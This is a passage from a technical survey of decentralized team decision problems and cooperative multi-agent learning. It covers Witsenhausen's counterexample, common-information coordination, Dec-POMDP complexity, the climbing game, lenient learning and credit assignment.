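Ho and Chu extended this result to dynamic teams with a partially nested structure. They kept the linear observations, Gaussian noise and quadratic loss, and showed how to turn such a team into an equivalent static one. Suppose the second pump operator now arrives later and reads the gauge after the first has pumped, so the second reading depends on u₁. The structure is partially nested if the second operator also has the first reading. The reduction then works as follows:

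1. The operators agree on their policies in advance. From the first reading, the second operator can therefore calculate u₁.
2. The second operator adds u₁ back to the second reading. The result is what the gauge would have shown if nobody had pumped, which no action can affect.
3. No information is lost, because the second operator can recover the actual reading by subtracting u₁ again. Any policy based on the actual readings has an equivalent based on the corrected ones.
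4. With the corrected readings, the team is static and its loss is still a convex quadratic function of the actions, so Radner's theorem applies and the optimum is linear.
5. The second operator's policy is linear in the corrected reading, which is itself a linear combination of the two actual readings. The policy is therefore linear in those as well.

In this example, the first operator subtracts a sixth of the first reading, and the second subtracts a ninth of the first reading and a sixth of the second. The expected loss is 0.583. The first operator subtracts slightly less than in the static version because the second is now better informed. In a longer chain, each agent makes the same correction for every predecessor that influenced its observation.

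In Witsenhausen's problem, the reduction fails at the first step because the second controller does not have the first one's observation. Witsenhausen found a different reduction that can turn any dynamic team into a static one. Mahajan and colleagues note that, for this problem, it produces two controllers whose observations are independent Gaussian variables. But the new loss has to include how likely the second observation would have been after the first controller's action. That makes the loss nonconvex, so Radner's theorem does not apply even though the team is now static.

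Signaling causes the same trouble when a team acts repeatedly. A quadratic problem is convex if two controllers each act once on noisy readings of the starting state. If they act twice, each controller's first action can affect what the other sees before its second action. The problem is then generally not convex, even among linear policies, because averaging two policies also changes the later observations, so the resulting actions are not the averages of the original ones. In some exceptions, signaling is possible but can't improve performance, and linear policies remain optimal.

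### A coordinator who knows only what everyone knows

The results of Radner and of Ho and Chu are of little use to a team that must choose between separate options, like "lift" and "wait", because there is no action halfway between them. For such teams, *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) develops a method based on common information.

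A hypothetical coordinator knows the common information but nobody's private information. The coordinator cannot choose the agents' actions directly, since the best actions may depend on what the agents see privately. Instead, it gives each agent a *prescription*, a rule such as "lift if your light is green, otherwise wait". The agent applies the rule to its private information to choose its action.

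This makes the search smaller even when everyone acts only once. Suppose two agents share one binary observation, each also has a private binary observation, and each chooses between two actions. An agent can receive four combinations of observations, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible policies, and the pair has 256. The coordinator handles each value of the shared observation separately. For each value, an agent has four possible rules for choosing an action from its private observation, so the pair has 16 combinations. The coordinator therefore compares 16 + 16 = 32 combinations instead of 256.

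The agents don't need a real coordinator. They all have the common information, so each can work out the same prescriptions and follow its own. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every joint policy of the original team corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

The method is most useful for teams that act over time. The coordinator keeps track of a probability distribution over the state of the world and everyone's private information, given the common information. Because the coordinator also chose the earlier prescriptions, it knows how the agents' past actions depended on what they saw. This restores dynamic programming, since the coordinator can start with the best prescriptions for the last step under each possible distribution and then work backward. The agents can do as well with just their private information and the coordinator's current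 distribution as they could by remembering the whole shared history.

### Two inspectors who compare notes overnight

In *one-step-delayed sharing*, each agent learns after one step what the others saw and did. Suppose two inspectors watch a machine that is faulty with probability 0.1 and whose condition doesn't change from day to day. Each morning, each inspector gets a reading, "alarm" or "quiet", that is correct with probability 0.8, independently of the other's. They then vote without talking, and they shut the machine down for the day only if both vote to do so. Running a faulty machine for a day incurs a loss of 1, and so does shutting down a sound one. Every evening they compare readings.

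The common information is all the readings up to yesterday, and the private information is this morning's reading. Let p be the probability of a fault given the common information. The votes don't affect the machine's condition or later readings, so the coordinator can minimize each day's cost separately. There are four rules per inspector and 16 pairs of rules, but only these are ever best:

| Probability of a fault, p | Best pair of rules | Expected cost today |
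|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | Both always vote to run | p |
| 0.06 to 0.5 | Both vote to close only after an alarm | 0.04 + 0.32p |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | One always votes to close, the other only after an alarm | 0.2 |
| Above 0.8 | Both always vote to close | 1 − p |

On the first day p is 0.1, so both inspectors follow their readings, and the expected cost is 0.072. If both see an alarm, p rises to 0.64 by the next morning. One inspector should then ignore the new reading and vote to close, so that the other's alarm is enough to close the machine. If both readings on the first day are quiet, p falls below 0.01, and both inspectors should vote to run the machine the next day, whatever they see. If the readings disagree, they cancel out and p stays at 0.1.

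The delay raises the expected cost. When p is 0.64, the expected cost is 0.2, but inspectors who could compare readings before voting would lower it to about 0.155 by closing the machine unless both readings were quiet. Still, the delay is short enough to keep the calculation small. Over three days there are 21 possible shared histories and 16 pairs of rules for each, or 336 comparisons. A search through complete three-day joint policies would cover 2⁸⁴, or about 2 × 10²⁵.

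A longer delay makes the prescriptions more complicated. If the inspectors shared their readings after two days, each would have two private readings and 16 possible rules. With a three-day delay there would be 256 rules, and with a five-day delay more than four billion. If they never shared anything, their private information would keep growing and the coordinator would have no data, so it would amount to a designer planning every decision in advance. The controllers in Witsenhausen's problem also share no observations, so the coordinator would have to choose the first controller's entire policy, which is the original problem.

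### The worst case

In 2002 Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved that it is *NEXP-complete* to decide whether a team in a Dec-POMDP can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time, and the NEXP-complete questions are the hardest in the class. No algorithm can answer all of them in polynomial time, whether or not P equals NP.

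The tiger problem, a common test case, shows why the best joint policy is hard to compute. Two agents stand in front of two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. At each step, each agent can listen or open either door, and it receives one of two noisy observations. Its policy has to specify an action for every sequence of observations it might receive. Ten steps allow 1,023 such sequences, including the empty one at the start, so each agent has 3¹⁰²³ possible policies, and the number of joint policies has 977 digits. The space needed to write down even one policy grows exponentially with the number of steps.

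The theorem implies that no planning method will be fast on every Dec-POMDP. Liu and colleagues point out that approximate solutions are hard in general too. Unlimited sharing would reduce the difficulty but not remove it, because the team would then be equivalent to one agent with a partial view of the world, and that problem is still PSPACE-hard. (PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and researchers generally believe that its hardest members take exponential time.)

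But the theorem does not imply that a given task is hard. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, report that an existing exact method solved the ten-step tiger problem in 271 seconds. This kind of method builds the joint policy piece by piece. It calculates an optimistic bound on the reward of each partial policy, for instance by assuming that the agents could share everything from then on. It extends the partial policy with the highest bound first and never needs to complete those whose bounds are too low. It also merges sequences of observations that lead to the same predictions. However, the same method ran out of memory on a box-pushing problem with only five steps.

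The worst case also has little bearing on whether a team can find a *good* policy. The warehouse robots don't need the best joint policy if an easily found one delivers nearly all the parcels. The theorem only rules out a general method that reliably finds the best policy or proves that no better one exists.

### Teams that can sometimes talk

Al-Husseini and colleagues study teams that can share information only in some situations, for instance because someone is jamming their signals in part of the area. In their *semi-decentralized* model, the time until an agent can next communicate is random and may depend on the state and on the agents' actions. Agents in contact put their observations and actions on a common "blackboard", while the others act on their own memories. An agent may therefore have a reason to go somewhere just to regain contact.

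Teams that never share, teams that always share and teams that share after a fixed delay are all special cases. So are teams that have to pay for messages. The model is also NEXP-complete, so occasional communication does not make the worst case easier. It can, however, make a large difference to the reward. The following table shows the expected reward of the best joint policy under three sharing arrangements:

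| Task (steps) | Never share | Share in some situations | Always share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (10) | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting (5) | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing (5) | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Mars rovers, beacons at drill sites (6) | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers, beacons at survey sites (6) | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation (7) | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

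The rovers do the same job in both versions of the Mars problem, but the communication beacons are in different places. Beacons at the drill sites provide almost the entire benefit of constant communication, while beacons at the survey sites provide none. In the evacuation problem, aircraft and boats take patients from aid stations to hospitals. Occasional sharing almost doubles the reward over seven steps but hardly matters over six, where the three values are all between 3.18 and 3.20. The value of a communication link therefore depends on when the team will need it.

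Sharing didn't always make planning faster either. The tiger problem took less than a second with occasional sharing and 271 seconds without it. But the Mars problem took 143 seconds with beacons at the survey sites and only 4 seconds when the rovers never shared, and the policy with beacons was no better.

### How much data learning takes

So far, the planner has known the probabilities that govern the world. A learner has to estimate them, which raises the question of how much experience it needs. Altabaa and Yang derive an answer from a graph of the information structure. They draw a point for every variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. The arrows into an action come from whatever the agent sees when it chooses that action. The analysis then has three steps:

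1. Delete every arrow that leads into an action. The remaining graph describes how the world responds to actions, however the agents choose them.
2. At each point in time, find the smallest set of past variables, visible or hidden, that separates the past observations from the future ones. Once you know these variables, the rest of the past does not help you predict what comes next.
3. Count the possible combinations of values of these variables. The largest count over all points in time measures how complicated the dynamics are.

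In a Dec-POMDP, the separating variable is the hidden state, so a warehouse with 1,000 possible states has a count of at most 1,000. If each observation depends on the entire history, the count can grow exponentially with time. Some structures make it much smaller. For example, 100 agents might each have two possible local states and two actions, with each agent's next state depending only on how many agents are in each state and how many take each action. Altabaa and Yang's bound is then about 41,000, compared with about 10⁶⁰ combinations if you track each agent individually.

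They prove that the amount of experience needed is at most polynomial in this count if the next few observations reveal enough about the separating variables. The bound grows with the seventh power of the count, so it is more useful for telling manageable problems from unmanageable ones than for estimating how much data a project will need.

This condition concerns learning the dynamics, not computing a joint policy. Because the first step deletes all the arrows into actions, the count does not depend on what the agents see when they act. Two teams in the same warehouse have the same count even if one has a classical structure and the other a nonclassical one. The information structure matters later, when the algorithm has estimated the dynamics and needs the best joint policy for them. Altabaa and Yang assume that a planning procedure provides this policy, and for a Dec-POMDP that procedure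 would have to solve the NEXP-complete problem.

### Learning what to communicate

Liu and colleagues consider computing time as well as data, in a setting where agents are penalized for the information they choose to share. The agents also share some information automatically, and the terms nonclassical and quasi-classical (partially nested) describe the information structure before they choose to share anything more.

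If a team's joint observations are informative, meaning that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different observations, planning becomes much easier for a single agent. For a team with a nonclassical information structure, finding a nearly optimal joint policy is still PSPACE-hard, even with several further assumptions. If communication carries a large penalty, the agents will share too little to turn the structure into a better one.

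A quasi-classical structure is more promising, but communication can spoil it. Liu and colleagues identify three conditions that prevent this, and they prove that the problem can become hard again if any one of them is missing:

- The agents decide what to share using only the common information. If an agent's private observation could affect whether it reports something, its silence would be a signal too.
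- The agents do not share or use past actions that had no effect on the state. Sharing such an action would give an agent influence over teammates who don't have the information behind it.
- For each agent, the joint observations of all the others can distinguish between different beliefs about the state, so that they can detect the effects of that agent's actions.

Under these conditions, one can rewrite the problem so that the coordinator's distribution over the state and private information depends only on the common information, not on the policies the agents followed. The coordinator then doesn't have to consider every possible past policy separately. Because the observations are informative, the coordinator can also forget old common information with little loss.

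For several sharing patterns, this produces algorithms that need quasi-polynomial time and data, meaning that both grow roughly like n raised to the power log n. At n = 1,000 that is about 10³⁰, which is enormous but far below the exponential 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Liu and colleagues restrict the guarantee to problems where choosing the best set of prescriptions for each step is easy, because in general that choice is NP-hard even when the coordinator has the right distribution.

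They also tested their algorithms on the tiger problem and on a three-by-three grid, starting from one-step-delayed sharing. Over ten steps of the tiger problem, the average reward was 3.31 without additional sharing, 3.69 with additional sharing at a small penalty (already subtracted), and 3.87 with full sharing. Over ten steps on the grid, the corresponding figures were 0.73, 1.03 and 0.15. The 0.15 cannot be the team optimum, since a team with more information could ignore the extra part and do at least as well as before. The algorithm or its training must have fallen short, even though full sharing is the most favorable structure in theory.

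### One planner or several learners

These results assume a planner who can choose the whole joint policy. Altabaa and Yang use a single learning algorithm that receives every agent's observations, and they describe their version for agents with different goals as "a centralized agent playing against itself." Liu and colleagues' algorithm likewise learns one model of the team's problem and computes a joint policy from it. A developer who uses centralized training can compute a joint policy this way and then give each agent its part. Decentralized learners have no such planner, although they may act under the same information structure.

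Suppose that both inspectors saw alarms yesterday, so p is 0.64, but that both are in the habit of always voting to run the machine. The expected cost is 0.64, more than three times the minimum of 0.2. A coordinator would compare all 16 pairs of rules and find a better one. But closing the machine takes two votes, so an inspector who experimented alone with voting to close would see no change in the result and have no reason to continue.

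Radner's theorem does not rule out this trap, because a vote is either yes or no and the loss is therefore not convex. Nayyar and colleagues note that the common procedure in which one agent at a time switches to its best reply until nobody can improve also finds, in general, only a person-by-person optimum. In the static version of the pump problem, such an optimum is also the best joint policy, because the operators' loss is convex and has no kinks. The inspectors share far more information than the pump operators do, but they can still get stuck at a person-by-person optimum that is not the best joint policy.

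## Why learners that each improve alone can stop short of the best joint policy

Decentralized learners can get stuck like the two inspectors because each one changes only its own policy. A shared reward ensures that their one-sided improvements eventually stop, but they may stop at a joint policy far from the best one.

### Every improvement helps everyone

In a *potential game*, whenever one player changes its action and the others keep theirs, the change in that player's payoff equals the change in a function called the potential, which is the same for all players. *Learning Approaches to the Witsenhausen Counterexample From a View of Potential Games*, by Li, Marden and Shamma, treats games where all players receive the same payoff as a special case, because the payoff itself is the potential.

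Suppose the agents take turns, and each changes its policy only if this increases the expected reward. If there are finitely many joint policies, this process must stop, because each change raises the expected reward and so the team never returns to a joint policy it has left. It stops at a person-by-person optimum, where no agent can increase the expected reward by changing only its own policy. Under the conditions of Radner's theorem, this is also the team optimum. In other problems, it may have a lower expected reward than the best joint policy.

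The argument depends on the agents taking turns to change their policies. If both respond at once to what the other did last, they can fail to coordinate forever, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side. A common remedy is *inertia*, where an agent sometimes keeps its policy even though it knows a better one, so that eventually only one agent changes its policy while the other keeps its own.

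### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced a small game that shows how learners end up on the wrong hill. Two agents each choose A, B or C at the same time, and both receive the reward in the table:

| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B | Column agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
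| Row agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Row agent plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The team optimum is for both agents to play A, for a reward of 11. If both play B, they get only 7, but this is also a person-by-person optimum because neither agent can raise the reward by switching alone. The reward would fall to −30 or 0 if only the row agent switched, and to −30 or 6 if only the column agent did.

The agents don't know the table, so they have to learn from the rewards they receive. In the simplest form of *Q-learning*, an agent keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward for each of its actions. After playing a and receiving the reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way toward r:

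Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)),

where α is the learning rate. At first the agents experiment a lot, so each faces a partner that acts almost at random. These are the average rewards against a partner that plays A, B and C equally often:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| Column agent | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

Both agents therefore start to favor C, although C is not part of either person-by-person optimum. When both play C they get 5, and the row agent could get 6 by switching to B. But B is risky while the column agent experiments, because it leads to −30 whenever the column agent tries A. Suppose the column agent plays A and B in a share ε/2 of the rounds each, and C in the rest. The row agent then gets 6 − 17.5ε on average from B and 5 − 5ε from C, so B is better only when ε is below 8%.

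Once the row agent has switched to B, the column agent can get 7 instead of 6 by also switching to B. The switch raises its average payoff when the row agent experiments in less than about 5% of rounds. Claus and Boutilier's simulated agents followed this path. Both started at C, the row agent moved to B, and then the column agent did too, and they stayed there. For A to become the row agent's best reply, the column agent would have to play A instead of B in more than 73% of rounds, which it has no reason to do.

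This problem is called *relative overgeneralization*. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, define it as a preference for an inferior equilibrium because its actions do better when the partner's action is arbitrary. In their example, choosing actions by their average reward across the partner's actions leads both agents directly to an inferior equilibrium. In the climbing game, it leads them first to C, and they reach the inferior equilibrium from there.

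With two agents, the problem can arise only if each has at least three actions. Suppose each agent could play only A or B, and both playing A was best. For the row agent's averages to favor B, the reward would have to be higher when only the row agent plays B than when only the column agent does, and for the column agent's averages to favor B, the opposite would have to be true. The averages could therefore mislead at most one agent.

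### Seeing what the partner did

Claus and Boutilier call agents like these *independent learners*, because they see only their own actions and rewards. After each round, a *joint-action learner* also sees what its partner did. In the climbing game, it can therefore estimate all nine entries of the table instead of three averages. It counts how often its partner has played each action as well.

A joint-action learner can miss the team optimum even though it can learn that A and A together yield 11, because it has to choose its own action without knowing what its partner will do. In Claus and Boutilier's basic version, it estimates the value of an action by multiplying each reward by how often the partner has played the corresponding action and adding up the results. If the partner has acted at random, the estimate for A is (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33. The independent learner's average is the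 same, so knowing the reward for each pair of actions doesn't change the estimate here.

In a simpler game, two matching actions earn 10 and mismatched actions earn nothing. Over 100 trials, both kinds of learners learned to coordinate quickly, and the joint-action learners were only slightly faster. In more complicated games, keeping counts of a partner's past actions can even slow an agent down. After the partner has played C for hundreds of rounds, it must play B many times before the agent's prediction changes.

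The additional information helped when the agents used it differently. Claus and Boutilier tested this in another game:

| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B | Column agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row agent plays A | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Row agent plays B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Row agent plays C | −10 | 0 | 10 |

With the basic rule, the agents sometimes settled on B and B, for a reward of 2, although both had learned that they could earn 10. An optimistic rule values each action by the reward it would earn if the partner chose the best matching action. This gives A and C the same value, so one agent often chose A while the other chose C, and they received −10. The agents reached 10 every time with a rule that also factored in how likely the partner was to choose the matching action. Combining optimistic values with the ordinary averages was just as reliable and lost less reward during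 learning.

In these small, preliminary experiments, seeing the partner's actions gave the agents better knowledge of the game. To reach the team optimum, they also needed a reason to take a risk on the partner, which the basic rule did not provide.

### Forgiving a partner's mistakes

An independent learner can be optimistic too. If A once earned 11, the −30 it earned at other times may have been due to the partner's experiments. In 2000 Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed that agents should update an estimate only when the new result is better. They proved that this finds the team optimum if neither the rewards nor the changes of state are random, but agents can choose the wrong action if either is. Suppose that when both agents choose B, they earn 14 half the time and 0 half the time, for the same average of 7. An optimistic agent then prefers B to A because it compares the 14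 with the 11 and ignores the zeros.

*Hysteretic* learning is less extreme. It uses the ordinary learning rate α when a reward is above the current estimate and a smaller rate β when it is below. Suppose β is a tenth of α and the column agent acts at random. The row agent's estimates in the climbing game then settle around 6.7 for A, 4.8 for B and 4.2 for C, which reverses the order of the plain averages. But a smaller β also inflates the estimates of actions with noisy rewards. If (B, B) earns 14 or 0 with equal probability, its estimate settles around 14/(1 + 0.1) = 12.7, which is more than the 11 that (A, A) earns. Bringing the estimate below 11 requires β to be more than 0.27 times α, but then the agent gives more weight to low rewards caused by its partner's actions.

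*Lenient* learning makes an agent less optimistic over time. The idea is that partners make most of their mistakes early, so an agent should ignore most bad results at first and learn from more of them later. In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature T that starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent plays the action. A result better than the agent's current estimate always changes the estimate, while a worse one changes it with probability 1 − exp(−1/(θT)), where θ sets how long the leniency lasts. If θ is 1, the agent learns from about 2% of bad results at first and about 39% after it has played the action 640 times.

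Wei and Luke tested these rules on three versions of the climbing game, with 10,000 runs each. All versions have the same average rewards. The table shows how often both agents learned to play A:

| Learning rule | Fixed rewards | Some rewards random | All rewards random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | 16.6% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Optimistic | 100% | 28.2% | 38.7% |
| Hysteretic | 100% | 74.5% | 25.6% |
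| Lenient | 99.99% | 99.3% | 90.2% |

The settings of every method were tuned separately for each game, so the table shows what a method can achieve when someone who already knows the right answer adjusts it. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, found a similar success rate of 16% for plain Q-learning with fixed rewards. But in their test with all rewards random, hysteretic learning never succeeded. They also found that changing only how quickly experimentation declines could make plain Q-learning fail in a game it had otherwise solved.

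Agents in larger teams need to forgive more low rewards, because it is more likely that someone is experimenting. If each of n agents experiments with probability ε, at least one of them does so with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 5%, this happens in about 10% of rounds for two agents and about 40% for ten. An agent that sees only its own reward can't tell whether a low one came from a teammate's experiment, bad luck, or its own bad choice.

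### Guarantees for decentralized learners

In the climbing game, only the agents change from one round to the next. In most applications, the agents also change the state of the world, so a good result may depend on what they did much earlier. When several agents learn at the same time, each one's estimates can become outdated whenever a partner changes its policy, and ordinary Q-learning may then keep cycling through the same policies.

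Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, solve this by dividing time into long phases. During a phase, each agent keeps its policy fixed apart from occasional random actions. Each agent therefore faces a stable environment and can use Q-learning to estimate its best reply to the others' policies. At the end of the phase, an agent whose policy is not close to a best reply either switches to one or keeps its policy out of inertia. If the phases are long enough and the team can get from any state to any other, the joint policy converges to a person-by-person optimum.

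For this, each agent has to observe the complete state of the world, its own actions and its own costs. It does not have to observe what the others do, or even know that they exist. But all the agents must start and end their phases together, so they need a common timetable.

A person-by-person optimum can be much worse than the best joint policy. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) gives an example in which two agents each choose between two actions. The cost is a if both choose the first action, −a if both choose the second, and a + 1 if they differ. When both choose the first action, neither agent will switch on its own, because that would raise the cost by 1. This holds even if a is a million and switching together would lower the cost to minus a million.

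Their algorithm uses the same observations but adds an *aspiration level*, which is the best score from a number of recent phases. After each phase, an agent scores its policy and compares the result with this level. It rarely experiments with a new policy if the score is about as high, but experiments often if the score is lower. The comparison covers only recent phases so that the agent can forget a score that random error may have raised above what any policy can achieve.

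The shared reward helps by making agents dissatisfied at the same time. Suppose two agents in the climbing game have settled on B and B, and the row agent tries A for a phase. Both receive −30, so both start to experiment, and they may happen to try A together. They then receive 11, which becomes their new standard, so the 7 they received for B and B no longer satisfies them. For any ε > 0, the experimentation rates, phase lengths and memory can be chosen so that the team eventually follows a team optimum with probability at least 1 − ε.

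This may take an extremely long time, though. Yongacoglu and colleagues first analyze an idealized version in which the agents know whether their joint policy is optimal. The share of phases they spend at a team optimum is then at least

1 − Σγ/(Σγ + Π(κ/m)),

where γ is an agent's rate of experimentation when satisfied, κ is its rate when dissatisfied, and m is the number of policies it can choose from. The sum Σ and the product Π are over the agents. In the climbing game m is 3. If κ is 0.5, this bound reaches 95% when each satisfied agent experiments in fewer than about 0.07% of phases. With ten states and three actions, each agent has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies, and the rate has to be below about two in a trillion. The bound is pessimistic because agents may also find the optimum through best replies, but in the worst case the algorithm is a random search.

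Both theorems also assume that the agents see the complete state. A warehouse robot that relies on its latest camera image may fail to find its best reply, even when all the other robots keep their policies fixed. Yongacoglu and colleagues report that engineers have successfully used similar algorithms with partial observations, for example to control interference in wireless networks, but the proofs do not cover those cases.

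### One policy for every agent

Developers often avoid separate learning by training one policy and giving every agent a copy. All the agents then change together, so this method is not limited to improvements that one agent can make alone. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies teams whose members are interchangeable, so that swapping two members' policies does not change the expected reward. If training reaches a point where no small change to the common policy improves that reward, no single agent can improve it either, however much that agent changes its own policy.

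To see why, suppose that one of ten agents could increase the expected reward by switching to some action. If all ten shift a small probability, say 0.1%, to that action, the chance that exactly one of them acts differently is about 1%, and the chance that two or more do is about 0.0045%. If the shift is small enough, the benefit from the first case outweighs any harm from the second, so a small common change would improve the reward. This contradicts the assumption that no such change could.

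This makes the common policy stable, but it also makes it harder to improve. Suppose two self-driving taxis can each drive a group of people home or to work. They earn 2 if they make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip. The best common policy is for each to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi tosses a coin, the average is 1.5 whatever the other does, so retraining only one gains nothing. They could average 2 only if both changed, in different ways.

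Emmons and colleagues tested how often small changes like this, different for each agent, could improve the best common policy they had found. In games with random rewards, two to five players and two to five actions, such changes could improve the policy in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. They could never improve it in games where the best outcomes require everyone to choose the same action.

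Different observations can remove the problem, because a common policy leads to identical behavior only if the agents see the same thing. If one taxi has an even number and the other an odd one, and each can read its own, both can follow the rule "drive home if your number is even, otherwise to work" and make different trips, which earns 2 every time.

### Regions that small steps cannot connect

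Even a central designer who adjusts all the agents at once can stop short of the best joint policy. In the three-controller chains in the section on Witsenhausen's problem, small adjustments could not improve any of three different divisions of labor. Han Feng and Javad Lavaei found systems in which the number of such local optima grows exponentially.

Their systems have n connected components, each with its own controller. Each controller observes only its own component and multiplies what it observes by a fixed number, its gain. Some combinations of gains are stable, meaning the system returns to rest after a disturbance. Under the others, disturbances can persist or grow and the cost becomes infinite, so a designer who improves the gains in small steps must stay among the stable combinations.

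As *Aggressive Local Search for Constrained Optimal Control Problems with Many Local Minima* (2019) reports, Feng and Lavaei proved that in one family of systems the stable combinations of gains form at least Fₙ separate regions. Fₙ is the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on, starting from n = 0, so there are at least 5 regions with four components and at least 10,946 with twenty. Each region has its own best controller, and a search that starts in one region can't reach another in small steps. The separation is due to the limits on what each controller can observe, because the stable combinations would form a single region if every controller could observe all the components.

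One way to escape an inferior locally optimal policy is to change the problem temporarily. *Escaping Locally Optimal Decentralized Control Polices via Damping* (2019) describes an experiment on a four-component system, in which 1,000 random starting points led to five different locally optimal solutions. The experiment then added artificial damping, which makes a system easier to stabilize, in small steps and improved each solution again after every step. Once damping reached about 0.2, the searches that had started from inferior solutions had all joined the path of a better one. A designer could follow that path back to the original system by gradually removing the damping. This requires a model of the system, because the agents can't add damping to the real one just by learning.

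### Witsenhausen's problem with 600 players

In 2009 Li and colleagues used potential games to search for a good policy in Witsenhausen's problem. They divided the positive starting states into about 600 short intervals and made each interval a player, whose action is the value to which the first controller moves any state in that interval. Negative states mirror the positive ones. If the two controllers were the players instead, the best linear policies, with a cost of 0.96, would be person-by-person optima of the game.

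For every combination of actions, the computer calculates the second controller's best reply and includes its error in the cost, rather than treating the second controller as a player. The second controller's policy therefore changes whenever an interval changes its action. In the original game, that policy would have stayed the same until the second controller's turn, so a change that helps only if both controllers adjust might have looked like a mistake.

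The players then learn as follows:

1. Each player calculates what every possible action would have earned in the last round, given what the other players did.
2. It adds these results to a running average that gives more weight to recent rounds.
3. If its last action still has the best average, it repeats it. Otherwise, it switches to the best action with probability 0.4 and repeats the last one with probability 0.6, which provides inertia.

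In a potential game, this procedure converges to an equilibrium with probability one. After about 850 rounds, it produced a staircase with a cost of 0.16708, slightly below the previous record of 0.16731. The steps slope upward a little, as in other good solutions, although nothing required the players to form a staircase or even to keep their values in increasing order. This staircase was not the team optimum, since Kron and colleagues later found a policy with a slightly lower cost.

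The result shows that one-sided improvements can add up to a much better joint policy if the designer chooses the players well, but not that two real controllers would discover the staircase by learning separately. Each of the 600 players needed the other players' actions and an exact model of the problem to calculate what every alternative would have earned. A decentralized learner sees only the reward for what the whole team actually did.

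## How learners earn credit for actions their teammates cannot see

A shared reward combines the contributions of every agent on the team. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each agent's action contributed to that reward. This is hard when agents cannot see what their teammates do, but language-model teams can get it wrong even when every agent can read the whole conversation.

### Rewards that a teammate earned

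Suppose two robots work in separate rooms, and each receives the sum of what both earn. Robot 1 can sort parcels, which earns 1, or wait, which earns nothing. Robot 2 is experimenting with two ways of loading a truck, one that earns 10 and one that earns nothing, and it tries each half the time.

Robot 1 should sort whatever robot 2 does. But it sees only the total, which is 11 or 1 when it sorts and 10 or 0 when it waits. If it tries each action once, it has a one in four chance of comparing a 1 for sorting with a 10 for waiting. After 50 tries of each action, waiting still has the higher average in about 14% of cases, and after 200 tries in about 2%. If robot 1 could see what robot 2 earned, it could subtract that amount and need to try each action only once.

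Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call such misleading signals *spurious rewards*, which come from a teammate's unobserved behavior. Random variation in these rewards eventually averages out, but the effect of a teammate's learning may not. Suppose robot 1 sorts for 100 rounds and then waits for 100, while robot 2 loads well 20% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 80% in the second. The average reward is 3 when robot 1 sorts (1 from sorting and 2 from robot 2's loading) and 8 when it waits, all from loading. Robot 1 therefore credits its own waiting with robot 2's progress, and it will not discover the mistake unless it tries sorting again.

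Here the learner's average reward for the best action is inaccurate, even though that action is best whatever the partner does. This differs from relative overgeneralization in the climbing game, where the averages were accurate but the best action depended on the partner.

### A teammate who stops trying

Sunehag and colleagues also describe the *lazy agent*, which stops exploring because its exploration disrupts a competent partner. In their example, a developer trains two soccer players on the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better scorer. The other's shots are usually worse for the team, so it learns not to shoot. Suppose a pass to the better player leads to a goal 30% of the time and a shot by the weaker player 5% of the time. When the weaker player shoots instead of passing, the team scores 0.25 fewer goals on average. The weaker player is right to pass for now,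 but without practice it will never become a second good scorer.

A lazy agent can have an accurate estimate, unlike an agent misled by spurious rewards. Laziness can also occur when neither agent's actions are hidden from the learner. Sunehag and colleagues attribute it to partial observability, but they found it in an experiment where one central learner received both agents' observations and chose both agents' actions.

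One proposed remedy is for the agents to share network weights, so that the weaker player can use what the better one has learned about shooting. If the agents need different roles, each can also receive a label identifying its role.

### Three ways to separate the contributions

A *difference reward* compares what the team earned with what it would have earned if one agent had done something else:

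Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a with agent i's action replaced by a default),

where a is the joint action and G is the shared reward. If the default is waiting, robot 1's difference reward for sorting is 11 − 10 = 1 when robot 2 loads well and 1 − 0 = 1 when it does not. The second term does not depend on what robot 1 did, so any change in its action that raises Dᵢ raises the shared reward by the same amount. However, someone has to calculate the reward for an action that did not happen. As Sunehag and colleagues note, this requires knowledge of the system's state, which is often impractical.

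Their own method, *value decomposition*, learns how to divide the reward. Each agent has a network that estimates a value Qᵢ from the agent's own history hᵢ and action aᵢ. Training adjusts all the networks together so that their sum predicts the team's future reward:

Q(h₁, …, hₙ, a₁, …, aₙ) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

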